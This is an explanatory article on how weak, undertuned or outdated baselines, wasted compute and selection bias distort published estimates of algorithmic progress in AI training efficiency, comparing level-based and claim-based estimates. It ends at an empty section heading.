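# How weak baselines affect estimates of algorithmic progress in AI

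## What algorithmic progress is and how a weak baseline creates a false gain

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better data and better methods, such as new network designs or training procedures. It excludes hardware progress, which makes each unit of computation cheaper. Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a rate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Researchers mostly report the improvements behind such a rate in papers that compare a new method with an older one. In many of those papers, they ran the older method badly, which produced some or all of the reported improvement.

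### Compute, loss and the scaling curve

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until it predicts text well. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

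In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. The loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.0, and a better model that always gives it 1 in 10 has a loss of 2.3. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale (20 and 10 in these two cases). Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing models between developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

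A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 of its models were all measured on one fixed set of the company's own code. They can be compared with each other, but not with a loss on Wikipedia articles. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. An estimate of progress based on pretraining loss therefore leaves out any gains made after pretraining.

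If a developer trains the same kind of model several times, with more compute each time, the loss falls along a fairly smooth line, the scaling curve. Ho and colleagues start from a standard formula for it:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow. The constants are specific to one method and one body of text. A better method's curve lies further to the left on a plot of loss against compute, and the horizontal distance between the two curves shows how much compute it saves.

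### The compute-equivalent gain

If method A reaches a certain performance with compute C, and method B reaches the same performance with C/f, then f is the compute-equivalent gain of B over A. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example in which a model built with A takes three times as much compute as one built with B to reach the same pretraining loss, so B has a gain of 3x. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function, f(C), because the two methods' scaling curves may not be parallel, in which case the saving grows or shrinks with the size of the training run. A figure such as 2x therefore strictly applies to only one amount of compute.

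Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute a developer uses. With a 2x gain, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP performs as well as the old method would with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer who adopts the new method and also doubles the compute used has four times the effective compute, although the hardware performs only twice as many operations.

Ho and colleagues calculate effective compute by treating better methods as if they enlarged the model and the dataset. Each year of progress multiplies model size, N, by one factor and dataset size, D, by another. Since compute is proportional to the product of N and D, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective model size doubles every 24 months (half a doubling a year) and effective data doubles every 12 months (one doubling a year), effective compute doubles one and a half times a year, or once every eight months.

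### Annual rates and halving times

The same progress can appear in print as "2.83x a year" or as "a halving every eight months". If the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor R each year, the halving time in months is

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln R

and in the other direction R = 2^(12/T). For T = 8 this gives 2 to the power 1.5, which is 2.83.

| Fall in required compute per year | Halving time | Total saving after three years |
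|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 8x |
| 2.83x | 8 months | 23x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 27x |
| 4x | 6 months | 64x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1,000x |
| 60x | 2 months | 216,000x |

A modest error in the estimated halving time becomes very large in a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to annual gains of between 1.8x and 5.3x. Over ten years, the slow end compounds to a saving of about 380x and the fast end to one of nearly 17 million x.

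### Baselines and false gains

A baseline is the older or simpler method that researchers compare a new one with. A compute-equivalent gain is the baseline's compute divided by the new method's, so it rises when the new method needs less compute or when the baseline appears to need more than it should. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) define using a weak baseline as underestimating the baseline's performance. In practice, a weak baseline is one that researchers tuned, trained or chose less well than they could have at the time. A false gain is a reported improvement that shrinks or disappears once somebody gives the baseline the same care as the new method.

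In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's new method, B, reaches a loss of 3.0 with 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The laboratory runs the old method, A, with settings copied from an earlier paper, finds that it needs 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same loss, and reports a 2x gain in compute efficiency. A second group then tries a range of learning rates for A. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With the best one, A reaches a loss of 3.0 with 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which reduces the estimated gain from B to 1.1x even though B has not changed.

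The loss is larger than it may look because gains multiply. The original 2x divides naturally into 1.82 × 1.1, where the 1.82 came from A's bad learning rate and only the 1.1 from B. On a logarithmic scale, about 14% of the claimed gain remains. If the compute required in a field halves every eight months, a 2x gain is worth eight months of progress and a 1.1x gain about five weeks. Multiplying the claimed gains from ten such papers would give 1,024x, while the retuned figures would give 2.6x.

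The phrase "at the time" introduces a complication. If any competent group could have found the better learning rate when A was new, the factor of 1.82 was never progress. If it took years of research to learn how to set A properly, that knowledge is itself algorithmic progress, and the paper's mistake was to credit it to B. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

Something close to the invented case has happened with optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined a recipe that many of the papers introducing these optimizers had used for their AdamW baseline. They found that changing only the learning rate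 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Better tuning therefore explains only part of the fall from the claimed speedups, since the last drop came with the larger model.

### Undertuned, outdated and unequal comparisons

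An undertuned baseline, like method A above, is the right method with the wrong settings. This happens easily because researchers spend months adjusting their own method and use the other one as they find it. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), a study of image classification with small datasets, reports that proposed methods usually had near-optimal settings while the baselines kept defaults that suit large datasets. In three setups, a properly tuned baseline beat the published baseline figures by about 6, 12 and 18 percentage points, but these margins are rough because the data splits and training procedures were not identical. Under *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, researchers should state how they trained and optimized their baselines as well as their own models.

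Two apparent safeguards against a weak baseline do not help much. The first is to rerun the baseline's published code and confirm the published number. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) argues from work on recommender systems that this reproduces the result without showing that the method was set up properly. The second is to give both methods identical settings, which is often unfair. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, one of the newer optimizers, works best with a weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them.

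An outdated baseline can be perfectly tuned and still be weak, because a better method already existed. Suppose B needs a third of the compute of a method from 2017, but a method from 2022 already needed 2.5x less compute than the 2017 one. B does have a 3x gain over the 2017 method, but it improves on the state of the art by only 1.2x. Anyone who multiplies the 3x by the earlier 2.5x counts most of the saving twice. The researchers have to replace the baseline, because retuning it can't fix this error.

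A comparison is flawed if the methods get unequal data or compute. McGreivy and Hakim found an extreme version of this problem in papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Researchers compared the speed of an approximate learned solver with that of a highly accurate conventional one, even though the conventional solver could have run faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that a method run at two different accuracies could, by this standard, appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. They required that solvers be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and that the conventional method be an efficient one. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 broke at least one of these two rules. That proportion comes from one area of computational physics, and there is no reason to assume that it holds for language models.

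Comparisons between language models can also create false gains. A developer can train the new model on cleaner text than the baseline and credit the difference to the network design. Better data counts as algorithmic progress, so the saving may be real even if the explanation is wrong. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of BERT's training compute. The essay warns that leaving out the teacher's compute produces an apparent efficiency gain. Stopping a comparison early can also mislead. Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers flip before the end of training, as the learning rate fell.

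### Who relies on the rate

Forecasters use rates of algorithmic progress to estimate when AI systems will reach a given capability. If a forecaster believes a capability requires a certain amount of effective compute, a faster rate makes the predicted date earlier, even if no one buys more chips. The Epoch AI essay cites a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra that originally put the median date for artificial general intelligence around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander later argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had assumed too little algorithmic progress. The rates also matter to the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own development.

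Estimates of algorithmic progress matter for policies that cap training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would restrict both large training runs and research on better algorithms, with limits low enough to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. Forethought gives the treaty's cap as 10²⁴ FLOP and its assumed rate of progress as 3x a year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the cap could achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. At 1.5x a year, it could achieve only what took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the case for restricting research as well as hardware would be much weaker.

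A cap on performance instead of compute has the same problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit on perplexity but point out that companies would keep finding better algorithms they could not yet use. If the limit were relaxed, or one company broke it, capabilities could rise very quickly. How much unused progress would accumulate depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

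A weak baseline is a fault in a single paper, but forecasters and treaty drafters need an estimate for the whole field. They need to know whether the false gains in individual papers carry over into that estimate and, if so, how much of a figure such as 2.83x a year is false.

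## Finding where published comparisons enter an efficiency estimate

A false gain in a single paper can affect an estimate for the whole field only if the estimate uses that paper's comparison. The best-known estimates don't use such comparisons. Their builders collected the performance and training compute of many separate models and worked out how the compute needed for a given performance fell over time. These estimates are level-based, because they rest on the absolute level each model reached. A claim-based estimate multiplies together the gains that papers report over their baselines. Anyone judging a figure for algorithmic progress should first find out which kind it is.

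### How baseline errors cancel or build up

Suppose researchers publish three improvements in a row, each building on the last. The original method needs compute C₀ to reach a set loss, and the three new methods need C₁, C₂ and C₃. If every team compares its method with a well-tuned version of the one before, the claimed gains multiply to

(C₀/C₁) × (C₁/C₂) × (C₂/C₃) = C₀/C₃

When each method is compared with the one before it, multiplying the claimed efficiency gains gives the same answer as comparing the first method with the last, because the intermediate compute figures cancel. For example, if the compute needed falls from 8 units to 4, then 2, then 1, the three 2x gains multiply to 8x, which is also the ratio of the first figure to the last.

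Now suppose each team ran its baseline badly, so that the baseline needed 1.5 times the compute it should have. Each paper reports 3x instead of 2x, and the product is 27x. The terms no longer cancel, because the second team measured 6 units for a method that its inventors had run with 4. Someone who ignores the comparisons and records only how much compute each method's inventors needed still finds 8 units at the start and 1 at the end.

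A claim-based total equals the true total multiplied by every baseline error along the way. A level-based total leaves those errors out, but it is still wrong if C₀ was too high from the beginning, which happens if the inventors of the oldest method trained it poorly.

### Least compute to reach a fixed score

The simplest level-based method is to fix a score and track the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the right label was among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. For each later network, they calculated the compute needed to reach that accuracy by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data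 (epochs). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations in each. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

Hernandez and Brown mostly retrained the networks themselves from public code, so their 44x estimate doesn't rely on published comparisons. Their own AlexNet run served as the baseline, and the estimate depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its inventors had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also replaced sudden drops in the newer networks' learning rates with a smooth decline, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet kept its original schedule. This may have put it at little disadvantage, because smoothing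 sped up early learning without much effect on final accuracy, and AlexNet's target was its own final accuracy. Other choices lowered the estimate, such as using AlexNet code that probably had better starting values for its parameters than the original.

The choice of target score affects the estimate more than any of these. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how fast the compute needed to reach several levels of ImageNet accuracy fell, this time counting only the network's first guess. The required compute halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.7 months for 88%. Early networks could reach an easy target with moderately more compute, but might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. An estimate based on a single accuracy threshold is therefore only one value from a very wide range.

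### Regressions with a time term

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one formula to all their models. Each model contributes its accuracy, compute, number of training images and year of publication. The formula for effective compute, in logarithms, is

effective compute = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

The coefficient α_compute measures how much extra compute helps, and α_year measures how much better later models are when compute and data are equal. Dividing α_year by α_compute converts a year of better methods into the extra compute that would have given the same improvement. The time in years for the required compute to halve is ln 2 × α_compute/α_year, which Erdil and Besiroglu estimate at about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Effective data has a matching formula.

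They also left out re-implementations of earlier models because they found the reported performance unreliable. This removes the only direct way for a weak baseline to enter a level-based dataset. When a team compares its new method with a careless rerun of an old one, it publishes two results, and someone compiling a dataset might record both. Dating the bad rerun to the old method makes early methods look worse than they were and raises the estimated rate of progress, while dating it to the new paper makes it look like an inefficient recent model and lowers the rate.

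Ho and colleagues carried the approach over to language models in the 2024 study behind the eight-month halving time. They added time terms to the scaling formula for loss:

L = E + (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−α_year(Y−Y₀)) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−β_year(Y−Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Effective data grows at a rate of β_year/β per year, effective model size at α_year/α, and effective compute at the sum of the two. The researchers gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and from 25 evaluations of their own, using three standard test sets of English text. Only about 231 of the models had a recorded loss, date, parameter count and dataset size. The researchers kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate the result.

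Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave a similar central figure, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of formula. They also warn about extrapolating over long periods. Their rate implies a saving of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000x.

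Anson Ho, the study's first author, reports in the Epoch AI essay that updated data left the central estimate at 3x a year but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5x and 64x. At the upper end, the compute needed would halve every two months. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the method, also found a bug in the code, which Ho says changed the numbers very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range close to what Ho and colleagues' original interval implies, with algorithmic efficiency gains of roughly 2–6x a year based on one 2024 study.

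### Lines and indices for recent models

For models released since 2023, researchers have mostly used benchmark scores instead of loss. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The slopes had a weighted average of 57x a year and a median of 16x.

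The slopes range from about 2x a year at one level to 30,000x at another. The steepest line begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later, and Epoch AI estimates that it used far less compute. Scher accepts that nobody developed a tenfold efficiency improvement in that week. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which a critic had singled out, lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x.

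Errors in the compute data are harder to deal with. Only the model that used the least compute at each level counts, so a model with underestimated compute can set the trend, while one with overestimated compute usually drops out. An early version of the analysis gave 200x a year because of a couple of wrong compute figures.

Scher calls the result catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. It could be faster than progress at the frontier because developers may train partly on the output of the first model that had the capability, and at the frontier no such model exists yet. Scher's figure also includes gains made after pretraining, which the 2024 study of language models excludes. The two rates can therefore differ without either being wrong. Overall, Scher expects catch-up progress of 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

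Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a capability index that can compare models which never took the same tests. They assume that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Then they related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

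C = k × log F + b

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data, which is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because the models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

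Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in k greatly changes the estimate. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4x a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family 20x, and with statistical error the full range is 1x to 50x. Scher objects that, with four models per family, the main estimate depends on only 12 models, fewer than the line-drawing method uses. When Ho, Denain and colleagues used that method on their own data, they got a median of about 10x, with a range of 2x to 400x.

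A related approach replaces the index with a time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and estimated algorithmic progress at roughly 3.5x a year.

These estimates required only each model's score, compute and date, so they didn't depend on a developer's claim that its model beat a rival by some factor.

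### Products of claimed gains

Claim-based figures are rarer in print, but it is natural for a developer to think in these terms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly discover "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x, and guessed that together they were worth perhaps 4x a year. The passage is the subject of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose writer admits to having no experience of training language models. At 4x a year, the saving over seven years would be about 16,000x, which the writer finds unbelievable.

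The essay's explanation is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and utilization falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, they could reasonably record a 1.5x multiplier. But if a forecaster multiplies that 1.5x by the growth in the company's compute, the forecast includes an improvement that only restored the earlier efficiency. It isn't known whether Amodei counted this way. He presented the 4x as a guess, and outsiders can't inspect the baselines behind the separate multipliers.

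Outsiders can check one case in Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study. The inventors of batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers, reported that it cut the operations needed to reach a certain accuracy by 14x. Hernandez and Brown measured a total saving of 25x for ShuffleNet, a network that used batch normalization. They credit at least 4.3x to sparser connections, which leaves at most 5.8x for batch normalization and residual connections (shortcuts between layers) combined. This is less than the 14x reported for batch normalization alone. A further 1.8x from EfficientNet brings the total to about 44x.

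Replacing the 5.8x with the published 14x would raise the total to 108x, and the annual rate over seven years from 1.7x to about 2x. The 14x may be a real gain, because the inventors measured it at a higher accuracy and on a different network. Multiplying it in would still give the wrong total, and only measuring the levels separately reveals the error.

Claim-based totals can also be too low, because they leave out any improvement that isn't on the list. The same 2026 essay credits 2–3x to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, less than 1.5x to five smaller changes combined, and a guess of 2x to the rest. The total is under 10x between 2018 and early 2026, or about 1.3x a year, lower than any of the level-based estimates. The list leaves out better data, methods for handling long texts, and the Transformer itself, the network design behind nearly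 all current language models. The writer also took most of the component figures from Gundlach and colleagues' reassessment rather than from the inventors' own papers, which probably removed much of the usual inflation.

Gains made after pretraining deserve particular suspicion. Epoch AI lists a 2023 study that attributes savings of 5x to 30x to individual post-training techniques. If three techniques each saved 10x, multiplying them would give 1,000x, and all three baselines would need checking.

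### The estimates side by side

| Source | What it measures | Fall in required compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Least compute for AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Regression on ImageNet models | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Regression on language models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8x–6.3x, later 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Model of task length and compute | 3.5x | 2x–40x |
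| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability index | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Scher | Lines through equal scores, 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x | 2x–200x (80%, around 20x) |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Component gains since 2018, without data or the Transformer | 1.3x | none |

The intervals for the two regressions are converted from halving times, except the later one for Ho and colleagues. Their 6.3x corresponds to a halving every 4.5 months; rounding that to five months gives 5.3x. The interval for Whitfill, Snodin and Becker comes from Epoch AI's list, which rounds their central estimate to 3x. Averaging the rows would make no sense because they cover different periods and different parts of training.

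Some figures that look similar don't belong in the table. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about 3x a year, but it starts from what users pay to run finished models. It takes the price trend for models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The result is the reduction in compute needed to use a model, which can be rapid even if training takes as much compute as before.

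The disagreement affects forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without extra hardware. The acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates disagreed more about the efficiency rate than about any other input.

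### Indirect routes into a level-based estimate

Weak baselines affect which models enter the dataset. A method usually has to beat a baseline to be published, so a weak baseline makes it easier to publish a mediocre one. That method then enters the dataset with its real compute and performance. In a regression, it counts as a recent model that uses compute poorly, which lowers the estimated rate of progress. In Scher's method, it normally has no effect because it sets no record. If this selection effect changes the estimate at all, it therefore lowers it.

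Missing models can instead make progress look faster. Epoch AI had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which would otherwise have been the first model in the dataset to reach Grok 3's level. Scher thinks it plausible that o1 used less compute than Grok 3. If it did, including it would have made the compute trend line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks is a more serious problem because it raises the recorded level. If later developers train on material that resembles the tests, their models score higher with the same compute without improving as much at other tasks, and this error does not cancel out. Under Scher's post, a critic argued that later models are more likely to have had such training and to have seen the test questions, and Scher agreed that both were important limitations. Scher's index also gives heavy weight to tasks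 in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anybody was training models for such tasks two years earlier. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho guesses that benchmark-specific training should make readers only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since models do generalize to some extent.

Estimates based on loss have a milder form of the problem, because researchers may gradually have adopted ways of splitting up and scoring the test text that lower the measured loss. Ho and colleagues accept this but argue that the fall in loss is too large for such changes to explain.

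Researchers can also estimate total progress correctly but attribute it to the wrong innovation. Hernandez and Brown relied partly on inventors' explanations of what made each network efficient, and they warn that inventors have an incentive to emphasize what is new. Regressions also leave the attribution uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Ho adds in the later essay that most of the progress in their data seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted the credit to more efficient use of parameters, while the total stayed much more stable. This uncertainty is acceptable for forecasting total progress, but not for predicting what will happen when the supply of better data runs out.

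### Selection bias

The 2024 regression faces a more basic objection, even if every recorded number is correct. It assumes that algorithmic quality depends only on the year, so all laboratories in 2022, for example, had equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that this can't be literally true, and that laboratories choose how much compute to use with some knowledge of how good their methods are.

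To see the effect, Whitfill ignores the limits set by model size and by the unpredictability of text. In logarithms the formula for loss then becomes

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The new term, ε, measures how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the trend for that year. The true rate of progress in data efficiency is β_year/β. A researcher who can't observe ε has to leave it out, and the regression then attributes its effect to the variables correlated with it.

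Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. Their low losses come partly from good methods, but the regression credits the data. The estimate of β comes out too high, and the rate of progress too low. Now suppose the laboratories with poor methods use the most data, to make up for them. Large datasets then seem to achieve little, β comes out too low, and the regression credits the passing years with improvement that really came from more data. The rate of progress is then too high. Whitfill's formula for the error in a large sample is

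estimated rate − true rate = −(r + s) × c/(v + c)

Here r is the true rate, s is the annual growth in log dataset size, c is the covariance between log dataset size and ε, and v is the variance of log dataset size around its trend over time. The error has the opposite sign to c, as long as c isn't too negative.

Either sign of c is plausible. A company with good data engineers may have both large datasets and good methods, which would make c positive. But c would be negative if companies with much better methods already had the best product with a moderate amount of data, and so had little reason to use more. A badly tuned model trained on an enormous dataset would also make c negative, so poor training can inflate the rate even if nobody publishes a comparison.

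Whitfill estimated the size of the effect in a simulation, using dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a value of β from published experiments. Whitfill set the true growth rate in data efficiency at 45% a year, roughly half of what the 2024 study had found, and randomly generated the differences in quality between laboratories. The regression estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Over the full range of correlations, the estimate was off by up to a factor of about four. The sizes of these errors depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume, so Whitfill cautions against taking them too seriously.

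Whitfill also speculatively estimates the size of the error. β is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the training method fixed, but around 0.04 in the 2024 regression. If the regression's β is nine times too small, then β_year/β is nine times too large. This factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate. If the whole 2.83x a year were overstated in this way, the true figure would be about 1.12x, and the required compute would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

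That calculation corrects β but not β_year, although the same selection would distort both. If selection alone had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, Whitfill's full formula would make the estimated rate equal to 9.25r + 8.25s. The regression's estimate for data efficiency was about 0.9, so r would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster than that. A negative r would mean that methods got worse over the decade. In this simplified setting, selection therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two values of β. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill allows that there could be many other reasons. The estimate could still be a large overstatement, but there is little support for a factor of nine.

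Ho concedes in the Epoch AI essay that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still holds that compute requirements fall severalfold each year, because different methods give that result and individual cases fit it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam after about the same amount of training compute. Ho derives a rate of 2–5x a year from this pair. However, Ho had to convert the higher score into a compute saving by estimating how scores rise with compute across other GPT models, and OpenAI's methods may also have changed between those models.

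The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. Several of the estimates use Epoch AI's data, and Whitfill argues that the same bias could affect almost any estimate drawn from models whose developers chose their own compute. Whitfill prefers experiments in which the researcher sets the compute or the algorithm. The capability index partly approximates this, since it estimates k from models that share a recipe and differ in size. But with only 12 such models, all from Meta, it can't distinguish a rate of 1x a year, which is no progress, from one of 50x.

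## Checking whether the older model was trained as well as it could have been

A level-based estimate doesn't use the baseline results reported in later papers, but it does take the earliest models as their developers trained them. If those developers used more compute than the methods of the time required, the starting compute figure is too high, and part of the later fall reflects the removal of that excess rather than better algorithms. This is the main way a weak baseline can raise a level-based estimate of the rate of progress.

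### The waste formula

A model's waste is the compute its developers actually used, divided by the least that would have given the same performance with the methods known at the time. A waste of 3 means that a team with the same knowledge and better settings could have matched the model with a third of the compute. The measured gain between two models is the ratio of their actual compute, so

measured gain = true gain × (waste in the old model / waste in the new model)

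Wasted compute biases the estimated rate of algorithmic progress only if the proportion wasted differs between the older and newer models. If both developers used three times as much compute as they needed, the waste cancels and the measured gain is correct.

Take the 44x gain that Hernandez and Brown measured between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0. Suppose AlexNet wasted a factor of 3 and EfficientNet-b0 a factor of 1.2. The true gain is then 44 × 1.2/3 = 17.6x, and over seven years the doubling time of efficiency rises from about 15 months to about 20. (Hernandez and Brown give 16 months for the uncorrected gain.) All the waste figures in this table are assumptions, not measurements:

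| Assumed waste, old model | Assumed waste, new model | True gain | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | same as old | 44x | 15 months | 1.7x |
| 3 | 1.2 | 17.6x | 20 months | 1.5x |
| 10 | 1.2 | 5.3x | 35 months | 1.3x |
| 1.2 | 3 | 110x | 12 months | 2.0x |

The case in the last row is a real possibility because developers have had less time to learn how to set up a new design. If the newer model is the worse-trained one, the measured gain is too low.

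Falling waste also distorts an annual rate more when the record is shorter. A fall in waste from 3 to 1.2 multiplies the annual gain by 1.14 if it happens over seven years, but by 1.58 if it happens over two. A large total gain is harder to attribute to falling waste. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000x saving for language models. For falling waste to account for half of the halvings behind that saving, the earliest models would have had to waste about 150 times as much as the latest ones. For the 44x figure, a ratio of 6.6 would be enough.

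### Waste on both sides of the AlexNet comparison

Some of Hernandez and Brown's checks give a rough measure of wasted training compute. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, so it used about 1.45 times as much compute as it needed for nearly the same performance. Their version of AlexNet may also have been worse than the original, since it reached about 79% accuracy and the original paper reported 83%. Hernandez and Brown tested on a single central crop of each photograph and did not establish whether the original figure came from the same kind of test. If it did, the original model would have passed 79.1% before its training ended, and the rerun used more compute than the original needed to reach that accuracy.

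The newer networks also used more compute than they needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, even after Hernandez and Brown smoothed their learning rates. ResNet-50, from 2015, was larger than this target required, and a scaled-down version reached it with 2.1 times less compute. Developers usually tune networks for final accuracy, but EfficientNet-b0 passed AlexNet's level after only four epochs. Hernandez and Brown therefore argue that tuning the newer networks for this target could only have raised the 44x estimate.

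Hernandez and Brown's selection of networks has the opposite effect. They compared AlexNet with the best of 15 later networks, two of which needed more compute than AlexNet. The network that needs the least compute is likely to be one whose settings happened to suit the target, so choosing it tends to select a recent network that wasted little compute. AlexNet was not selected from a group in this way. Hernandez and Brown did try a range of learning rates to check the suggested settings, but only on ResNet-18, a later network.

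### What researchers found when they retrained older designs

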